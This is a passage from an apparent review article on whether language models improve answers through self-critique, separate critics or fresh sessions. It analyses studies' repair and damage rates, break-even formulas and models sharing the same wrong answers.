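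Temperature alone cannot explain the disagreement, because Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero and still saw losses. The prompts matter more. Both groups found that asking a model to look for errors does harm and that a milder prompt does less. Their figures for GPT-4 Turbo under mild prompts differ by only about a point, so the papers' results conflict less than their titles do.

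The remaining difference is what each group counts as success. Liu and colleagues compare the reviewed answer with a single answer, and any gain supports their claim that the ability exists. They do not compare it with independent answers that use the same amount of compute, although voting among three answers had raised GPT-3.5's score on school mathematics by almost 6 points. They also describe self-critique as related to step-by-step reasoning, and one of their results supports this. When GPT-3.5 first answered CommonSenseQA without explaining its reasoning, asking it to review its answer and reason before deciding raised its accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt gave the same 75.92% with no review.

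Their additional test with Qwen 2.5 models produced much larger gains. The 14-billion-parameter version went from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K under the neutral prompts. But its first answers were worse than those of the 3-billion-parameter version, which scored 85.2%. A larger model would normally do better, which suggests that the first prompt suited it poorly. If so, the review was again correcting weak first answers.

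### Revision compared with answering again

A model that reviews its answer gets a second attempt at the question, which can change the answer without any real checking. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) separated the effect of checking from that of a second attempt by having models either revise their first answer or answer the question anew, ten times each. The study tested five models on 709 mathematical questions from MalAlgoQA, in which the model picks which of four explanations leads to a given answer. Two other tests used 250 questions about the order of events and 908 film reviews, for which the model guessed the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10.

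On MalAlgoQA, the models had some ability to detect doubtful answers, changing their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones. But accuracy barely moved, because the changed answers were often still wrong and the models also replaced some right answers with wrong ones. For four of the five models, accuracy after revising was not statistically different from accuracy on a fresh attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse after revising, scoring 80.9% compared with 82.9% on a fresh attempt.

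Results on the film ratings were even worse. Models changed poor ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as good ones, and the average squared error rose for all five models, by 8% to 29%. This was partly due to the prompt, which presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. A neutral prompt that allowed a change only for a specific error led to far fewer revisions and a smaller loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate the loss.

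Tao and colleagues report that no model improved significantly in any test, but their table contains one exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on questions about the order of events was 53.0% when it answered again and 54.8% when it revised its answer. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only four or five questions.

They then told each model whether its first answer on MalAlgoQA was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option, so the model only had to fix its errors, not find them. A model that dropped its wrong answer and guessed at random among the other three options would correct 33.3% of its errors on average.

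| Model | First answer right | Right after ordinary review | Wrong answers repaired when told they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 77.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 41.3% |

Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 beat the guessing rate, and the two weakest models did about half as well as random guessing. Accuracy still rose for every model, by 1.1 to 7.4 points over ordinary review, partly because models told that their answer was right kept it at least 97% of the time. An answer key therefore helps models keep right answers as well as identify wrong ones, which is why the earlier studies that relied on one looked so successful.

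Tao and colleagues explain the near-zero gain by noting that the model wrote the draft from the question alone, so rereading it adds no information about the answer. This is true of an ideal reasoner, but a second look can help someone who did not get everything out of the question the first time. In their own comparison with people, paid annotators, mostly non-experts, received the same questions and no outside information, and their average accuracy on MalAlgoQA rose from 83.0% to 88.0% on the second attempt. The annotators may have worked hastily at first, and a model that has already reasoned at length probably has less left to gain.

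Two newer models showed the same pattern on MalAlgoQA. After review, GPT-5 mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%, averaged over five runs. The drop was about as large as the variation between runs for GPT-5 mini and somewhat larger than that variation for GPT-5.2, so review helped neither model and may have done slight harm.

### Tasks where self-critique still helps

Prompted self-critique works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This is true of lists and biographies because the model can check each item separately, and Kamoi and colleagues single out Chain-of-Verification as a legitimate success for this reason. The improved answer is shorter, which is a good trade if a false item does more harm than a missing one.

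Some tasks have answers that anyone can check against the request. In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and a single calculation shows whether a solution works. Checking that a text contains certain words is just as simple. An ordinary program can often do such checks more reliably than a model. The experiment with the word lists also suggests stating the requirement in the first prompt before adding a review.

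Self-critique may also improve style and tone. Madaan and colleagues found their largest gains in tasks such as making a chatbot's reply more engaging, where a text can be better or worse without being false. Huang and colleagues accept that self-critique may help change a response's style or make it safer, since models are better at judging whether a text is inappropriate than at finding errors in reasoning. The size of these gains is uncertain because the first prompts were weak.

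In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B questions that invite a stereotype but do not contain enough information to answer. Repeated instructions to avoid bias raised its accuracy on questions about age from 58.6% to 87.0%. The correct answer was always that the answer is unknown, so a model that answered "unknown" more often would also have improved. The instruction might have worked as well in the first prompt. In a separate test on toxic text, the model often produced a less toxic version when it revised. But when it was shown two of its own versions, it picked the less toxic one less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity.

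## Why finding an error does not guarantee a correct answer

When Tao and colleagues told five models which of their answers were wrong, the models corrected only 17% to 41% of them. Even a critic that caught every error would have left most of those answers wrong. A critic's effect on accuracy also depends on how often it rejects correct drafts and what the writer does after each rejection.

### The net effect of a critic

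Let a be the share of drafts that are right before review, so 1 − a are wrong. The critic rejects a share r of the wrong drafts (its recall), and the writer repairs a share q of those. This adds (1 − a)rq to accuracy. The critic also rejects a share f of the right drafts (its false-rejection rate), and the writer damages a share d of those, which subtracts afd. Together:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)rq − afd

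In the invented example from the first section, a = 0.6, r = 0.5, q = 0.4, f = 0.1 and d = 0.5. The gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the loss is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03, so accuracy rises by 5 percentage points. The formula omits miscorrections, which replace one wrong answer with another, because they do not change accuracy.

The formula is exact when all five figures come from the same set of drafts. When someone applies the figures to new questions, the result is a forecast and may be wrong.

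Rearranging it shows that review raises accuracy only if a is below rq/(rq + fd). A better writer leaves fewer wrong drafts to repair and more right drafts to damage, so the same critic can help a weak writer and harm a strong one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a matching limit for repeated review. If each round has a fixed chance of repairing a wrong answer and a fixed chance of damaging a right one, accuracy converges to the repair chance divided by the sum of the two. With chances of 20% and 5%, accuracy rises towards 80% if it starts at 60% and falls towards 80% if it starts at 90%. The theory fixes these chances separately for each question, and over a whole test the limit is only a rough guide because the easiest errors are repaired in the first rounds.

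### One hundred olympiad problems

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted what happened each time a critic rejected a solution. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three critics reviewed the same drafts: Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each critic accepted or rejected each draft without seeing the correct answer, and Gemini revised each rejected draft once. A program graded the numerical answers.

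| | Self-critique | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| – repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – miscorrected | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right drafts rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| – damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answers after review | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

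Self-critique had the highest recall, 85%, but the writer repaired only 22% of the rejected wrong drafts. The formula gives a gain of 6 points (0.48 × 0.85 × 0.22 − 0.52 × 0.35 × 0.17). With gpt-oss-20b as the critic, recall was 56%, but the writer repaired 44% of the rejected wrong drafts and damaged no correct ones, for a gain of 12 points. Llama's critiques changed no answers and doubled the number of tokens. Llama often restated the writer's reasoning in polished language and marked it as correct, including one solution that gave 6 instead of 133.

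The gain with gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the gain from self-critique is not (p = 0.146), and neither is the difference in final accuracy between the two critics (p = 0.238). There is much stronger evidence that the critics differ in false rejections. Self-critique rejected 17 correct drafts that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened.

The set-up complicates the comparison. A provider's token limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as acceptances, which can only have lowered its recall but may also have hidden some false rejections. All three critics saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may not have seen errors near the beginning. The study used only one writer, and all the problems had numerical answers.

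The experiment also has no equal-compute comparison. Self-critique used 3.3 times as many tokens as a single answer, and review by gpt-oss-20b used 5.3 times as many. With the same number of tokens, the writer could have generated three or five independent answers for a vote.

### How a stubborn writer hides a bad critic

Self-critique wrongly rejected about a third of the correct drafts, but it damaged only three of them because the writer ignored 15 of the 18 false rejections. Each time the writer did change its answer, the new answer was wrong. In one case, the writer had correctly counted 17 circles through points of a triangle. The critic objected that the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of any triangle, must reduce the count, and the writer changed its answer to 7.

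If the writer had followed all 18 false rejections and ended up wrong each time, it would have finished with 52 + 9 − 18 = 43 right answers. This is a worst case, because the writer would also have revised the nine rejected wrong drafts it left unchanged. It fixed 9 of the 32 rejected wrong drafts it did revise, and at that rate it would have fixed two or three of these nine. Even if it had fixed all nine, the total would be 52, the same as without a critic. Following gpt-oss-20b's single false rejection would have lost at most one right answer.

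A low damage rate can therefore come from a good critic or from a writer that mostly ignores criticism, including good advice. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using copies of gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one design, a planner broke down the problem, a writer solved it and a critic sent back comments. In the other, three copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

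| | Separate critic | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 34% | 94% |
| Useful criticism that led to a repair | 5% | 29% |
| Right answers kept after a false rejection | 92% | 71% |
| First submissions that were right | 73% | 79% |

The separate critic was more often right, but the group acted on criticism far more often and solved more problems. The group also abandoned correct answers more often after false alarms. Both designs did better than a single copy, which was right on 57% of its first submissions, but they used 8 and 13 times as many tokens over all attempts.

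The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show that the gap came from how criticism reached the writer. The group's rules also required everyone to approve the answer again after an objection, which makes changes more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore varied the separate-critic design. When the writer had to acknowledge each criticism, useful criticism changed its next answer only 17.5% of the time, and accuracy after all attempts fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The writer could comply by mentioning the criticism without changing its answer. If the writer instead accepted wrong criticism, the same false rejections would do far more harm.

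### "Detection without correction"

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, distinguish four outcomes when a model reviews an earlier answer. The model can keep a right answer, keep a wrong one, correct a wrong one, or replace a wrong one with another wrong one. They consider the last outcome, the "detection without correction" of the title, the main reason that multi-stage pipelines disappoint.

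They tested five models, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to gpt-4.1, on four tests: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (the two hardest levels of MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and the AIME mathematics competition. Not every model took every test. Either a model reviewed its own answers once, or three copies of the same model debated for five rounds. In the 14 combinations with enough data, between 53% and 94% of changed answers ended up wrong.

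These figures need careful reading because the researchers count any changed answer as a detected error. They acknowledge that this cannot distinguish a deliberate revision from random variation, a new calculation or a formatting difference. A person who checked 30 selected cases agreed with the program in 22 of them about whether the answer had changed, although five of the eight disagreements involved replies without a readable answer.

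A high share of changes that end wrong also need not lower accuracy. If every change started from a wrong answer, even a 94% miscorrection rate would leave 6% of the changes as gains. The debate results show how loosely the two figures are related:

| Debate among three copies | Changes that ended wrong | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 94% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
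| gpt-4.1, AIME | 84% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, harder mathematics | 80% | 67.4% | 66.2% |
| gpt-4.1, harder mathematics | 79% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, harder mathematics | 73% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| gpt-4.1, graduate science | 67% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, harder mathematics | 64% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate science | 53% | 68.6% | 74.1% |

GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points on AIME although 84% of its answer changes ended in a wrong answer. Most of the gain came between the first and second rounds, and Nilayam and colleagues attribute that step's gain to majority voting among the copies. They predict that adding agents, rounds or reviews cannot raise expected accuracy while most changes end in a wrong answer. The AIME result contradicts this as a general rule because, in the formula, the change in accuracy is repairs minus damage, and the miscorrection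 rate measures neither.

Changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer, and they count the ones that ended wrong as miscorrections. This is hard to reconcile with Llama's nine-point loss in debate. At most eight of its 426 changes would have started from a right answer, while 27 ended in one, so the individual answers should have improved. A vote among three copies could still get worse if copies with different wrong answers converged on one of them, so the loss alone does not show that the 2% figure is wrong.

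Self-critique is a cleaner test because there is no vote. On the same school mathematics questions, Llama changed 159 answers, of which 18 ended right, and its accuracy fell by 10 points. The debate figures imply about 100 questions per run, so three runs of self-critique would give about 300 reviews and a net loss of about 30 right answers. At least 30 of the 159 changes, or 19%, would then have turned right answers into wrong ones. On graduate science questions, GPT-4.1 changed 126 answers and 43 of them ended right, yet its accuracy fell by 2 points, or about 12 answers. This implies that about 55 of the changes, or 44%, turned right answers into wrong ones.

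Replies without a readable answer, which were fewer than 6% of the total, could explain part of the loss because the researchers left them out of the count of changes. Even if every one replaced a right answer, damage would still make up at least 7% of the changes for Llama and 14% for gpt-4.1. The 2% figure may be an average dominated by the much more numerous debate changes, but it cannot be right for these two cases, where part of what the paper calls miscorrection is damage.

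Its finding that some models change their answers much more readily than others is sounder. On the harder mathematics questions, gpt-4.1 changed its answer in 9.2% of debate steps and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.3%. The researchers also repeated an early debate experiment on school mathematics, which had found gains with GPT-3.5. In one run of 100 questions each, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini began above 90% accuracy and stayed within 0.7 percentage points of where they started.

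### What a perfect detector could add

Repairs were rare in all of these experiments, which limits what better detection can achieve. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, calculated this limit for Llama 2 7B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. The model solved 27.8% of them on its first attempt. A small detector then flagged suspicious solutions, mainly by checking their equations and whether they used the numbers in the question. The model retried each flagged question, and the new answer replaced the old one.

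The detector flagged 540 solutions, of which 473 were wrong and 67 right. The second attempts repaired 58 of the wrong ones (12.3%) and damaged 50 of the right ones (74.6%), for a net gain of eight questions, well within chance. With R as the repair rate and D as the damage rate among flagged solutions, retries raise accuracy only if the share of flags that point to a wrong solution is above:

D/(R + D) = 0.746/(0.123 + 0.746) = 85.9%

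The detector reached 87.6%, just above this break-even point. If all 540 flagged solutions had been wrong and the repair rate had stayed the same, the model would have answered about 66 more questions correctly, a gain of 5 points. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would have produced about the same gain.

Two thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation for the detector to find. In one question, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Llama multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and 4, and doubled the result to get $82 instead of $18. All four calculations are correct, but the plan is wrong. Only about 16% of the wrong solutions had correct steps before their first false equation, so in most cases a retry was a fresh attempt at a question the model had just failed.

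Llama 2 7B is weak by current standards. A stronger model would probably repair more of its small slips, but its remaining errors may be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its own errors, 17%, though this was only about 5 of 30. All three models were worse at correcting an error when given a hint about its location. By contrast, when the critic supplied the right value in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the repair rate for molecular formulas was about 97%.

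### Predicting failure and preventing it

Agents work through a task in many steps, so a critic can intervene before the final answer. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic with 0.6 billion parameters to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail. It separated failing from succeeding runs with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic estimated the risk of failure at more than 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per task.

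They tested four versions of the system, combining the two responses with raw or recalibrated risk estimates. On the multi-fact questions of HotpotQA, none of them improved on the agent's own success rate:

| Agent's model | No critic | Best version with the critic | Perfect prediction (estimate) | Better of two runs, perfect choice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
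| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

The harm came mainly from the interruptions. Nearly all the damaged runs had an intervention at one of the first two steps, in tasks that the agent would otherwise have solved immediately. After one of its actions was undone, an agent often dropped a right answer and began a needless search, which set off further alarms. When Qwen3-8B was interrupted at random steps as often as the critic interrupted it, it succeeded 49% of the time, close to the 51% with the critic in the same comparison. A more detailed explanation of the suspected problem raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% without a critic. It lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

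A critic 23 times larger did not predict failures better, probably because the training data came from too few kinds of task. Even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish two runs and choosing the better one could add more because it interrupts neither run, although that estimate assumes the better run is always chosen.

Whether the warnings helped or hurt depended on how often the agent failed without them. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded only 5.8% of the time, and the warnings raised this to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues suggest predicting the effect with a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the critic. In their ALFWorld pilot, the agent failed 89% of the time alone, and the warnings rescued about 12% of the failing runs and disrupted about 56% of the succeeding ones. Because 89% exceeds the break-even failure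 rate of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, they correctly expected a gain. The method requires few runs but is imprecise at such low success rates, since 50 tasks yield only about five successes from which to estimate the disruption rate.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns that a critic may also get a high AUROC by telling hard tasks from easy ones, or weak models from strong ones, rather than by spotting a run going wrong. Vasudev and colleagues held out only 21 tasks to test their critic, so differences in difficulty could have contributed to its score. The coding study recommends judging an alarm by whether the response it triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure, and comparing responses at equal numbers of attempts.

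### Revising only when it pays

A system can also use the break-even rule to decide which drafts to revise. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, did this for questions about financial reports, using three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters and three sets of questions. They listed the facts each answer had to state, then counted how many a revision recovered and how many it damaged. An ordinary request to check the draft against the report and revise it recovered 8.1% of the missing or wrong facts but damaged 6.7% of the right ones. At these average rates, a revision can be expected to help only when at least 45% of a draft's required facts are missing or wrong.

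In one of their examples, an answer gives two correct figures from a table but puts each in the other's column. An ordinary check confirms that both figures appear in the report and leaves the swap in place. Their method first estimates how much of the draft is wrong and returns it unchanged if the estimate is below break-even. Otherwise, it tells the model which relation to check and where to look, and permits only a small addition or replacement. It allowed revision of 54% of drafts, recovered 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.1% of the right ones. After the draft, it used 56% more tokens than the ordinary check but fewer than the three more elaborate methods in the comparison.

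Tests that removed or changed parts of the method suggest that pointing to the evidence and limiting the edit helped most, though these tests covered two of the nine combinations of model and question set. The decision whether to revise may therefore account for only a small part of the improvement. That decision also depends on estimates of the repair and damage rates, which came from between 910 and 6,251 labelled examples for each question set.

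## Using a different model or a fresh session as the critic

A model that critiques its own draft has the same training as the writer and often sees the same conversation. A user can easily reduce this overlap by pasting the draft into a new session with the same model, which has no record of how the draft was written, or by giving it to a model from another company. In Tanveer's test on 100 olympiad problems, the outside critic gpt-oss-20b made far fewer false rejections than the writer did when reviewing its own work. However, the test used only one outside critic and one set of problems, so it is unclear whether that critic did better because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer.

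### Four kinds of independence

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four ways a critic can be independent of the writer. Suppose a model has written a tutorial after a long exchange with a user. A critic has context independence if it sees the tutorial but not the exchange. It has temporal independence if it reviews the tutorial once, with no memory of earlier reviews, and structural independence if it does not work under the writer or defer to its conclusions. It has model independence if its weights differ from the writer's, usually because another company trained it. Song also varies whether the critic sees the user's original request.

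Chain-of-Verification worked better when the model answered its checking questions without seeing the draft. In an earlier preprint by Song, a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms without finding more errors. In a pilot of his, one model worked successively as worker, verifier and director, and the later stages, which could see the earlier conclusions, only confirmed them. Neither preprint has been peer reviewed, and Song does not rely on their conclusions.

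*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026), another single-author preprint, explains mathematically why independence should matter. A critic's approval is informative only if it goes to right drafts at a higher rate than to wrong ones. In the invented example from the first section, the critic accepted 54 of 60 right drafts and 20 of 40 wrong ones, so an accepted draft was right 73% of the time, up from 60% before review. If a critic accepted every right draft and 99% of the wrong ones, an accepted draft would be right 60.2% of the time, and the review would be almost useless.

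Repeating the review does not help if the critic fails in the same places each time. In the example, three independent approvals would raise the chance that the draft is right to about 90%, but if the critic accepts the same wrong drafts every time, the chance stays at 73% however many approvals it gives. Brilliant uses the term "shared blind spots" for the kinds of question on which writer and critic tend to fail together. His bounds assume that the critic has no other source of information about the answer, so they don't apply to a critic that runs a program or consults a document. He expects a fresh session of the same model to remove part of the overlap in failures, a prediction that can be checked against Song's experiment.

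### One hundred and fifty planted errors

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted 150 plausible errors, five per piece, such as a wrong number or an off-by-one bug. Song ran ten kinds of review three times each on every piece, for a total of 900 reviews. Claude was the critic in four of the ten kinds. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash were the critics in two each, one with the original request and one without.

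A program compared the faults each critic reported with the planted errors, using line numbers, keywords and error types. Precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error. Recall in this experiment is the share of planted errors the critic found, rather than the share of wrong drafts it rejected. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Song calculated all three for each review, then averaged each measure across reviews.

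| Critic | Saw the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
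| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

All the scores are low, and even the best critic missed about 60% of the errors in a single review. The precision figures are probably too low, because the scoring counted genuine defects other than the planted ones as false alarms.

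Moving Claude's review to a fresh session raised F1 by 1.5 points, and replacing Claude with GPT-5.4 raised it by a further 3.7 points, but neither difference is statistically significant. Of the nine other kinds of review, only the second review in the same session differed significantly from Claude's fresh-session review (p = 0.011 after correction for multiple tests), and it was worse. Song notes that the lack of a significant difference does not show that the critics are equally good. The 8.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has an uncorrected p-value of 0.020, but it would not be significant after the same correction.

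### How an earlier result disappeared

Song had already used the 360 reviews by Claude in the first version of *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which reported that reviewing in a fresh session was significantly better than reviewing in the same session. That test covered only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same session 25.7%. In the second run, the same session scored higher, at 28.6% against 25.0%.

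Song later found that the script that wrote the result files for the third run of same-session reviews already contained 92% of the fault descriptions word for word. He could not confirm that the descriptions came from the model, so he excluded the run, which raised the average for same-session review from 24.5% to 27.1%. The corrected version of the preprint no longer claims an advantage over a single self-review. The other records of Claude's reviews also lack the model's raw output, and Song describes them as unverified. He also left out 14 outside-model reviews because the calls had failed. Counting these as reviews that found nothing would lower GPT-5.4's best score from 32.3% to 30.9%.

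Tsui's experiments gave reason to expect a larger gain from a fresh session, where the model receives the draft as a user's text and not as its own reply. The gain may have been small because the same-session critic was also explicitly asked to look for errors, so it did not have to reopen a finished answer unprompted. Song also argued for a fresh session because a working session often accumulates 50,000 tokens or more, and a model loses track of details in one that long. But each of his test pieces came from one fixed prompt, so the sessions were probably much shorter.

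Using a fresh session also had no clear effect on which errors Claude found. For any two reviews, Song divided the number of planted errors found in both by the number found in at least one. This overlap was 60% between fresh-session and same-session reviews, compared with 52% and 62% between repeated reviews within each setting.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation, because only the same-session critic knew the original request. Claude scored 23.8% in a fresh session with the request and 28.6% without it. Withholding the request also raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, by 2.2 and 3.0 points, but not GPT-5.4's. Song suggests that a critic without the request has to judge the text on its merits instead of checking it against a list of requirements. He did not test these differences for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed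 calls count as zero.

### Two reviews by one model or by two

The strongest result concerns pairs of reviews. Song counted how many of the 150 planted errors at least one of two reviews had found:

| Pair of reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |
| Claude in a fresh session, twice | 64 (42.7%) |
| Claude in the same session and GPT-5.4 | 77 (51.3%) |
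| Claude in the same session, twice | 53 (35.3%) |

Claude's first fresh-session review found 56 errors. A second one added only 8, whereas a review by GPT-5.4 added 29. The 14-percentage-point difference between the two pairs of reviews is significant (p = 0.006 after correction; 95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points).

But GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors in that run, as many as two Claude reviews together, so the mixed pair might have done better only because it included the stronger reviewer. Separating the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one requires comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, which Song could do for the 29 pieces where no call failed. The mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors in those pieces, and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 points is not significant (p = 0.18), so the experiment supports adding a strong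 second reviewer but does not establish that it must be a different model.

The 56.7% for mixed pairs and 42.7% for Claude pairs are the highest figures from the three runs, and the lowest were 44.7% and 30.0%. In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English, and the matching program compared them with Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. GPT-5.4 worked inside a coding agent that could read files in its folder. Song has no record of which folder that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, although none of its findings mentions them. The pairs had the same number of reviews but may have used different amounts of computing, which Song could not measure for most critics.

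The best critic seemed to depend on the type of text. On the programs, Claude's fresh-session review had the highest F1, 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On the tutorials, all six reviews by outside models (30.1% to 42.1%) scored higher than all four by Claude (17.4% to 24.5%). Each category has only ten pieces, and Song gives no margins of error for these scores.

An outside critic can also raise false alarms because it lacks knowledge that the writer has. Song used keywords to attribute 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. In 136 of them, the critic claimed that a feature or tool associated with the writer's model family did not exist. If the writer revised its answer to satisfy such a complaint, it would make a correct answer worse.

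Song looked for the same pattern elsewhere, with mixed results. On 12 news articles already rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, three reviews by GPT-5.4 together found 77% of 43 known errors, compared with 56% for three by Claude. But only 13% to 16% of the faults the critics reported matched a known error. He also reanalysed 900 answers from a public set of error-detection results from early 2024. There, reviews by two different models found 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the same model (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2 points).

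The experiment is limited as evidence about hallucination because Claude deliberately inserted all 150 errors into its own text. They are therefore unlikely to reflect Claude's mistaken beliefs, which are the errors a critic with different training should be most useful for catching.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

A second model cannot correct a belief that it shares with the model that wrote the answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share wrong answers, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option.

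One study compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

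Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also did, even when they had none of these in common. On HELM, agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher for models from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increases were about 1.4 points for accuracy and 6.6 for a shared company. Kim, Garg and colleagues take the effect of accuracy as a sign that newer models may be converging even where they look different. If so, the strongest available critic may also be the most likely to share a strong writer's errors.

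The study shows which models agree but not why. Developers probably train on much of the same public text, so the same misconception can reach several models. A wrong option can also be tempting in itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often for this reason. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

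Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models and found seven questions on which at least 36 chose the same "wrong" option. On six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such cases are rare and could explain only a small part of the agreement. A larger uncertainty is whether the figures apply to open questions, which allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice tests do. The three chatbots asked for Kalai's dissertation, for example, invented three different titles.

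How much a second model helps therefore depends on the type of error. Asking the original model again is often enough to expose a confabulation. A second model would help more with errors that the original model repeats every time, but those include common misconceptions, which other models are more likely to share.

Shared errors also distort a critic's ratings of a writer. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was larger for models from its own company. The judge also underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

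### Judges that favor their own text

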